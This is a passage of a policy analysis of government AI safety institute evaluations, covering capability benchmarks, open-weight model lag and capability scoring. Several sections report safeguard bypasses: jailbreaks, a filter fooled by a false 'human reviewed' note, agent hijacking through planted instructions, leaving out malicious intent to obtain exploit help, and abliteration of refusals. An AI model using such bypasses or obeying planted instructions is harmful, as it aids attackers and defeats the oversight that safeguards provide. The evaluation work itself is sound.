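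Neither test included direct questions about biological weapons. US AISI and UK AISI wrote that US AISI remained uncertain how o1's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risks, and they recommended laboratory uplift studies. UK AISI also tested the models' biological capabilities but did not publish its findings on either model.

#### Safeguards

The results of the tests of Sonnet's safeguards were much clearer. UK AISI tested the new Sonnet with an unmodified jailbreak it had developed against the older one. The new model complied with 78 percent of a set of harmful requests on the first try, and with 98 percent in at least one of five tries. The jailbreak left its accuracy on difficult science questions almost unchanged, at about 60 percent. When Sonnet was working as an agent, a simple attack raised its compliance with harmful tasks from 13 to 84 percent.

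US AISI reached a similar result with publicly available jailbreaks. These figures matter for thresholds because some developers might argue that a law should exempt a capable model if it refuses dangerous requests. Refusal training alone was a poor basis for such an exemption, at least in late 2024. The tests did not cover other measures against misuse, such as banning a customer's account.

#### Stated limits

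The institutes warned readers not to take the results "as an indication" that a model is safe or suitable for release, and said the comparisons between models were only an aid to research. The testers had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do with more resources.

The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied had trouble using tools and formatting its output. US AISI and UK AISI worked around some of these problems, but warned that a version better optimized for tools might do better on many of the tests. These problems could explain why o1 fell 17 points behind the upgraded Sonnet in software engineering. A law that used pre-release scores would need a rule for cases where the developer supplies a model that does not yet work properly.

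### One model measured twice

The upgraded Sonnet was the subject of the November report and a comparison model in the December one. The two reports therefore provide an unplanned check on whether the tests give consistent results.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet in the November report | Upgraded Sonnet in the December report |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US AISI) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK AISI) | 90% | 90% |
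| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level (UK AISI) | 36% | 46% |
| 9 machine learning projects (US AISI) | 57% | 49% at most |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 67% |

Three of the five scores barely changed. The apprentice-level score rose by ten points, but that is only roughly the difference between solving five of 14 challenges and six of 13. UK AISI had one fewer challenge at this level in December. The machine learning score fell by at least eight points, since the best comparison model in December scored 49 percent. By then US AISI had changed the rules, allowing 100 messages per attempt instead of 60 and adding a limit on computing time. The testers had also used a pre-release version of Sonnet in November and the released version in December.

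If a law had set its threshold at 40 percent of apprentice-level challenges, Sonnet would have been below it in November and above it a month later. With a threshold of 50 percent on the machine learning projects, Sonnet would have gone from above to below. The model had not gained or lost any ability that a legislator would care about. A capability threshold would need far more tasks than these tests used, a fixed set-up and a margin of error written into the rule.

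Even the o1 report is inconsistent about the apprentice-level figure. Its opening summary gives o1 46 percent, while the detailed results and NIST's web summary give 36 percent. The lower figure is probably right because it appears in two places, but it does not match any whole number of challenges out of 13 (five would be 38 percent). Readers can find such problems only because the institutes published the details.

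### What the companies reported

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) contained the first official mention of the o1 tests. A system card is a document that a developer publishes alongside a model to describe its abilities, tests and risks. A single sentence in the card states that the two institutes had evaluated a version of o1 before release and that the card did not include the results. The sentence did not give scores, the subjects tested or an overall conclusion. The joint report provided this information 13 days later.

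In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with CAISI on their own websites. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI's own account, has three paragraphs and no scores, and refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws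 within one business day.

This is impressive work, and the public learned exactly what CAISI had found. But it concerns the security of one product, and a weak model in a badly designed product could have the same flaws. OpenAI's post also mentions that CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but it gives no results for those evaluations. Those capabilities are much closer to what a legal threshold has to measure.

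OpenAI cites UK AISI's view that the company's safeguards against biological misuse had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. OpenAI quotes no comparable judgment from CAISI.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testers' access in more detail. The company gave both organizations models with every level of protection, from none to full, along with early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that detect and block jailbreaks. Testers saw the scores the filters assigned to each attempt, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to working. They also received internal documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed before.

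The testers found, for instance, that they could get past an early filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the text. Another attack led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of only fixing the specific flaw. But the company generally attributes the findings to "government red-teamers", so readers can't tell which were CAISI's and which were UK AISI's. It also doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded or how capable the models were without safeguards.

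Both companies had an interest in publishing these accounts, in which the government finds a flaw and the developer promptly fixes it. They would have had less reason to publish a finding that a model was more dangerous than its developer had claimed. The accounts are still specific enough to be useful, and they show that the agreements had practical results.

### Why the results stay confidential

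NIST's slides connect confidentiality to two purposes, improving safeguards and developing test methods. In the case of safeguards, a description of a working jailbreak helps the developer block it, but publishing that description before the fix would also help anyone who wants to use the jailbreak.

The access that the companies describe in their posts suggests why they would want confidentiality, though they do not argue for it directly. Anthropic gave testers internal documents and a list of known weaknesses. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and noted that real attackers would not have such help. Developers would probably share less if they expected the material to appear in a public report. They also have commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model's abilities from competitors.

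UK AISI kept most of its hacking challenges private, partly so that developers would not train models on them. According to the same slides, CAISI has separate agreements with outside organizations that give it private benchmarks and proprietary data. In March 2026, it also began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

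These reasons justify withholding jailbreaks, test questions and design details, but they are weaker grounds for withholding an overall score once a model is on sale. The 2024 reports gave dozens of scores and withheld the private challenges, the exact wording of the attacks and the British biology results. The agreements then in force evidently allowed this, at least when the developer did not object.

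### More than 40 evaluations and two full reports

NIST said that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations" by May 2026, including some of advanced models that developers had not yet released. The preceding sentence in NIST's statement is about testing under the agreements, both before and after release, so the figure presumably excludes CAISI's reports on Chinese models. CAISI had by then published full reports on two American models, so the public had seen fewer than one in 20 of these evaluations.

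The exact fraction depends on what CAISI counts as an evaluation. NIST did not break the figure down by developer, model or subject, and a single model may account for several evaluations. Anthropic, for example, had the government test several versions of its filters. The 40 evaluations could therefore cover 40 models or perhaps a dozen. CAISI has also published some scores for American models as comparisons in its reports on Chinese models. NIST's list of updates includes a further joint exercise with UK AISI from mid-2026, but the entry's summary does not identify a model.

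Even on a generous count, most of the evidence is not public, and the published part is a poor sample. Both published reports date from the institute's first months of testing and cover models that developers have long since surpassed. There is no comparable report from the later period, when CAISI had more partners, more agencies involved and an agreement to test in classified settings. Outsiders can't tell whether its methods have improved since 2024, or whether it has fixed the problems with small task sets and changing rules.

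Readers also cannot infer anything from CAISI's silence about a particular model. The tests may have found nothing worrying, the developer may have fixed what the tests found, the results may have been too sensitive to publish, or CAISI may never have tested the model. The release of a tested model does not prove that it passed, because neither 2024 report had a pass mark and CAISI has no power to stop a release.

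The sequence of results is the most useful thing legislators are missing. There were more than 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, or about two a month. If CAISI used some of the same tests throughout, its files could show how quickly hacking or biology scores rose from one generation of models to the next, and would provide many more scores for checking a compute threshold. Officials with access to the files may already be able to do that analysis. Legislators without access have only two sets of scores, published a month apart, and can't draw a trend from them.

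## Published assessments of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models than about the American ones it tests confidentially. Between September 2025 and September 2026, it released assessments of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, some with error margins and detailed notes on method. These assessments include comparison scores for American models, which are the best recent public record of CAISI's tests on them.

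### Testing without the developer's permission

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how CAISI downloaded the model's weights (its trained parameters) from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, did not have to agree to the test, and its staff could not see the questions or change the model partway through. Another laboratory can download the same weights and repeat the parts of the assessment that use public benchmarks.

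CAISI ran a compressed version of the model, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. It also followed Z.ai's recommended settings. To check that neither the compression nor a set-up mistake had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, one in science and one in mathematics.

The results apply to the model that anyone can download. CAISI did not test the online services of Z.ai or DeepSeek, and it warned that these services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

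Testers who use this method have to wait for the weights. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an online model on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and did not say who hosted the model.

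### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI published its first assessment of this kind on September 30, 2025, in response to the AI Action Plan. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with academic institutions and federal agencies.

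CAISI found that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek's models on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, and that downloads of DeepSeek models had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

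In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI had released that month. CAISI published the results in December alongside the earlier scores. The table below gives some of the scores as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
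| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In hacking tests, it scored 14 points higher than V3.1 on CVE-Bench but made no gain on Cybench, where OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss beat it by almost ten points. The American models GPT-5 and Opus 4 are level on CVE-Bench but 27 points apart on Cybench, so a legal capability threshold of 60 percent would cover both models on CVE-Bench but only GPT-5 on Cybench. CAISI gave no error margins for these scores.

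### GLM-5.2 and the American models beside it

CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and then GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. It completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. The model's overall ability was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

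| Model | ExploitBench (hacking) | CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking) | PortBench (software) | SWE-Bench Verified (software) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 91.4 ± 2.0 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
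| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

The margins appear to be standard errors, which CAISI also uses in its bar charts, so a 95 percent confidence interval would be about twice as wide.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The testers give the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The model can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw, starting with simple steps such as reaching the faulty code or making it crash. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The score is the percentage of all flags earned, so a model can score 20 percent without completing an attack.

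CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. In PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, the model rewrites command-line tools in a different programming language.

Three of the four rows are government measurements of American models, although the title of CAISI's report mentions only a Chinese one. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards (the filters around the model) switched off, to measure their full capabilities. The public versions have those filters on, so CAISI presumably needed the developers' help to get the versions it tested. It needed no permission to test the open-weight Chinese model.

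The American scores may still be somewhat low. CAISI left the models' own refusal training active, and a model that declines part of a hacking task earns less credit. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals, so any refusals by the American models would make their lead look smaller than it is.

Mythos Preview earned more than 2.5 times as many ExploitBench flags as GLM-5.2. The order of the American models changes with the benchmark. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are within three points of each other on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 leads by 22 points on CTF-Archive.

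Public benchmarks can overstate a model's coding ability. GLM-5.2 is 14 points behind Mythos Preview on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 38 points behind on PortBench, which developers have not seen. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because porting a whole program is a different job from fixing a reported bug. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own uncontaminated software benchmark. All four models score above 90 percent on GPQA Diamond, so the test is of little use for comparing them.

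### Kimi K3 and a second score for GLM-5.2

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3's hacking ability with ExploitBench and "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
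| Flaws exploited as far as arbitrary code execution | Not stated in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American ExploitBench average comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage. The other figures come directly from UK AISI and CAISI.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two American models did so in six and seven. It never achieved arbitrary code execution in a browser. The network was easier to attack because its designers built in a path for the attacker and included no active defenders, whereas the browser flaws require the model to construct a new exploit against modern code. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave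 it initial access. Kimi K3 would meet a threshold based on completing this network attack at least once, but not one based on arbitrary code execution in ExploitBench.

The averages in the network test also need careful interpretation. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 17 of 32 has therefore done less than half of the work.

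GLM-5.2's score of 24 percent on ExploitBench differs from the 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report, published six days earlier. Neither document explains the difference. If both scores have a standard error of about 0.9 points, the gap is roughly two standard errors of the difference, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 20.

However, the true margin is probably wider than 0.9. CAISI does not state how many times it ran the benchmark, but 0.9 is almost exactly the margin that three full runs would give if every flag were an independent result (3 × 41 × 16 = 1,968 flags). Flags for the same flaw tend to occur together, since a model that gets far with an attack has usually passed the easier stages too, and treating them as independent makes the margin too narrow. Chance is therefore a better explanation than it first appears.

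A change in the set-up could also be responsible. CAISI's report specifies its own version of the benchmark, a limit of 300 messages per task and a setting called AutoNudge, and the joint assessment mentions none of these. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right until the institutes publish the details. Until then, it is safest to compare scores from the same exercise. Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by eight points in the joint assessment, but using GLM-5.2's score from CAISI's report would increase the lead to almost eleven.

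UK AISI and CAISI also used a method based on Item Response Theory to combine their results into a single cyber capability estimate for each model. Kimi K3's estimate has a wider confidence interval than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench.

### Hijacking and safeguards

CAISI's security tests cover agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions for an agent to follow. CAISI had also tried this attack on ChatGPT Agent. In the 2025 assessment, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

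GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tested it in a simulated office, with attacks planted in made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. For each model, CAISI identified the most effective of 31 public attacks and used that one in the real test. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second result is weaker because the tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of planting it. Still, the 2025 finding was clearly about DeepSeek's models of that time, not Chinese models in general.

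Tests of safeguards against misuse show a similar change. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.

But it never refused in the ten ExploitBench tasks, which require the model to build a working attack but mention no bad intention. Someone who wants help with an attack may therefore only need to leave out the motive. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks either.

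GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results are therefore evidence about the model's safeguards, but they provide little evidence about how useful it would be to someone planning harm.

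For these tests, CAISI ran the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them, and the Chinese models without added filters, as someone who downloaded them could. That person could also remove the refusal training, for instance by "abliteration" (editing the parameters responsible for refusals). CAISI did not test such versions, and it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

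Resistance to hijacking is more durable than refusals because it protects the person running the model, who has no reason to remove it. A company that uses GLM-5.2 to sort its email benefits from the improvement since DeepSeek's R1-0528. GLM-5.2's refusals give potential victims very little protection from a hacker who has downloaded the model, because the hacker can remove those refusals.

### How many months behind

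In CAISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 matched two American models, Opus 4.6 in hacking and GPT-5.2 overall. It came out about four months after Opus 4.6 and about six months after GPT-5.2.

UK AISI made a separate estimate in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as cryptography or attacking websites. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on these tasks at all four levels of difficulty. The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

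The two institutes therefore agree closely on tests of separate skills, where both picked Opus 4.6 as the nearest match. UK AISI's range is wider because it includes long attacks. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 draws on ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and two older benchmarks, none of which requires a model to work its way through a whole network. UK AISI gave less weight to the seven-month figure because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, but attacking a simulated network is arguably closer to what a real attacker has to do.

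Other researchers have produced similar figures. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to estimate a lag of about 5.7 months. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking, based on GLM-5.3.

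| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder | Open models generally | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open models since January 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
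| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's combined cyber score | 6–7 months |

All of these estimates put the open models four to seven months behind, but they disagree about where the gap is larger. CAISI found a larger gap overall than in hacking, while Epoch AI's two estimates show a larger gap in hacking. The estimates cover different models and dates, so they may not contradict each other, but the disagreement means that a legislator should not rely much on a difference of two months.

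An open-weight model can also be only a few months behind and still be much less capable. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months before the release of GLM-5.2, scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. The four-month figure shows only when the best closed models were as good as GLM-5.2 is. UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

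The forum post *How far behind are open models?* describes a further bias in comparisons that look for the first model to pass a given score. That model has often had a lucky result. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so luck tends to favor closed models and can make open models' lag look longer.

### Token budgets and effort

Both institutes limit how much work a model may do on each task. CAISI gave models a budget of one million "weighted tokens" on CTF-Archive and PortBench. It counts the text a model writes at full weight, new text it reads at 23 percent, and all the text it reads, including repeats, at 2 percent. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 600,000 tokens of new material, and rereading its own history brings its total reading to 20 million. Its weighted total is

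300,000 + (0.23 × 600,000) + (0.02 × 20,000,000) = 838,000

which is within the budget. UK AISI allowed five attempts at each short task, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 100 million tokens for each network attack.

One objection is that equal budgets are unfair to cheap models. UK AISI calculated that a 100-million-token network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker with $85 could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. A test that gives every model the same number of tokens leaves this out. (In 2025, CAISI had found one American model 35 percent cheaper than DeepSeek V3.1 at similar performance, so price comparisons go out of date quickly too.)

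Token budgets affect scores. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so a small budget can lower the scores of closed models as well as open-weight ones. UK AISI checked for this effect by raising the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before.

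That check addresses whether a low limit distorted the four-month estimate. It does not cover an attacker who uses a cheaper model to get far more tokens for the same money. Extra tokens would not always help, however. In the network attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and UK AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to plan over a long task.

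Scores also depend on how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. UK AISI said that its set-up probably understated the open-weight models' capabilities slightly, because it had not tried to tune its methods to them. In its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Prompting is only one way to get more out of an open-weight model, since anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also train it further.

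### GLM-5.3 and the effect of further training

GLM-5.3 is an example of this. Z.ai announced it on August 14, 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its security controls. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the first, most expensive stage. The card also states that GLM-5.3 more than doubles GLM-5.2's scores on benchmarks for building exploits.

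Z.ai reported 54.4 percent on ExploitBench for GLM-5.3 and 78.0 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. GLM-5.3's score is an increase of 2.3 to 2.5 times over the two July scores for GLM-5.2, in line with Z.ai's claim, though Z.ai ran its own test and may have used different settings. The score is also close to the 57.2 percent that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify flaws in source code, Z.ai reported 84.5 percent for GLM-5.3 and 83.8 percent for Mythos 5.

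CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in an assessment published on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on October 30 and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This finding independently supports Z.ai's own claim of a doubling.

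Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards and bypassed them 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in that contrast, but other researchers can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks on it.

The claim that the two models share a base model comes from the developer. It is plausible, given the two months between the releases, and outsiders can examine it because both sets of weights are public. Two models usually differ in size, pretraining data and later training all at once, so nobody can tell which change improved the scores. If the claim is right, GLM-5.3 is an unusually clean test case because its size and pretraining data stayed the same. Its ability to build exploits still more than doubled, which weakens the case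 for a threshold based on training compute.

In the model card, Z.ai calls the new hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai was therefore trying to improve this ability, though the size of the gain may have surprised it. Another group with the GLM-5.2 weights could have attempted the same training, but it would have needed suitable practice tasks, substantial computing power and people who knew how to run it.

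CAISI's July score for GLM-5.2 thus fairly measured the model as Z.ai released it, but understated what a skilled developer could achieve with the same base model by August. A legislator who uses such a score to decide that an open-weight model falls below a capability threshold would have to allow for further training.

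## How benchmark scores are combined into one capability scale

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 by comparing two numbers, each summarizing a model's results on many benchmarks. A single scale appeals to legislators because they could in principle write a threshold on it into law. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model from April 2026, shows how the scale works and how much its results depend on the choices behind it. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, and critics disputed the figure.

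### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the evaluation on May 1. Two of the benchmarks were held out: PortBench and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. Only a few outside parties may have seen the semi-private tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, followed by the combined score with its 95 percent confidence interval.

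| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
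| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own benchmark results as showing that the model matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. V4 Pro cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price.

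### From test results to an ability score

The combined score comes from a method based on Item Response Theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

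where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73 percent of the time, and if two units higher, 88 percent.

A model's ability (θ) and a task's difficulty (δ) can't be observed directly, so CAISI estimated them by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty estimate, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability estimate. The models need not all be run on the same benchmarks, as long as the benchmarks used for different models overlap enough to link their results.

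This version of IRT has one number per task, so it is called the one-parameter logistic, or 1PL, model. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well. Under 1PL, if two AI models attempt the same tasks, their positions on the capability scale depend only on their weighted totals, and a model earns no extra credit for solving the hard tasks rather than the easy ones.

CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. If every problem counted equally instead, the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive would far outweigh the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME. If the rule applies to the nine benchmarks in the table, CTF-Archive and ARC-AGI-2 would each carry a fifth of the total weight, because each is the only benchmark in its domain. The two software and two science benchmarks would carry a tenth each, and the three mathematics benchmarks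 a fifteenth each. A single OTIS-AIME problem would then count about three times as much as a single hacking challenge.

The formula assumes that each answer is right or wrong, but PortBench gives partial credit for a program that passes only some of its hidden tests. CAISI doesn't explain in its description of the method how those scores enter the calculation.

### What 460 points mean

Adding the same amount to every θ and every δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary and only differences are meaningful. CAISI sets the units so that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten, as in chess Elo ratings. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points.

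GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference of 460 points. The ratio of their odds is

10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

Suppose V4 Pro solves a certain task half the time, which is odds of 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 should then have odds of about 14 to 1, and 14 ÷ 15 is about 93 percent. The same gap in points looks quite different on easier or harder tasks:

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6 (199 points higher) | GPT-5.5 (460 points higher) |
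|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The factor of 14 applies to the odds of solving a single task, and the odds ratios calculated from benchmark scores are smaller. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and V4 Pro scored 32 percent, a difference of about a factor of five in odds. The two figures can be consistent, because a benchmark contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, and these pull the two averages together.

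### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. For each country it picks out the frontier models, meaning those that scored higher than any earlier model from that country, and fits a straight line through them. The lag is the horizontal distance between a Chinese model and the American line:

lag = (American line at the Chinese model's release date − Chinese model's score) ÷ American points gained per month

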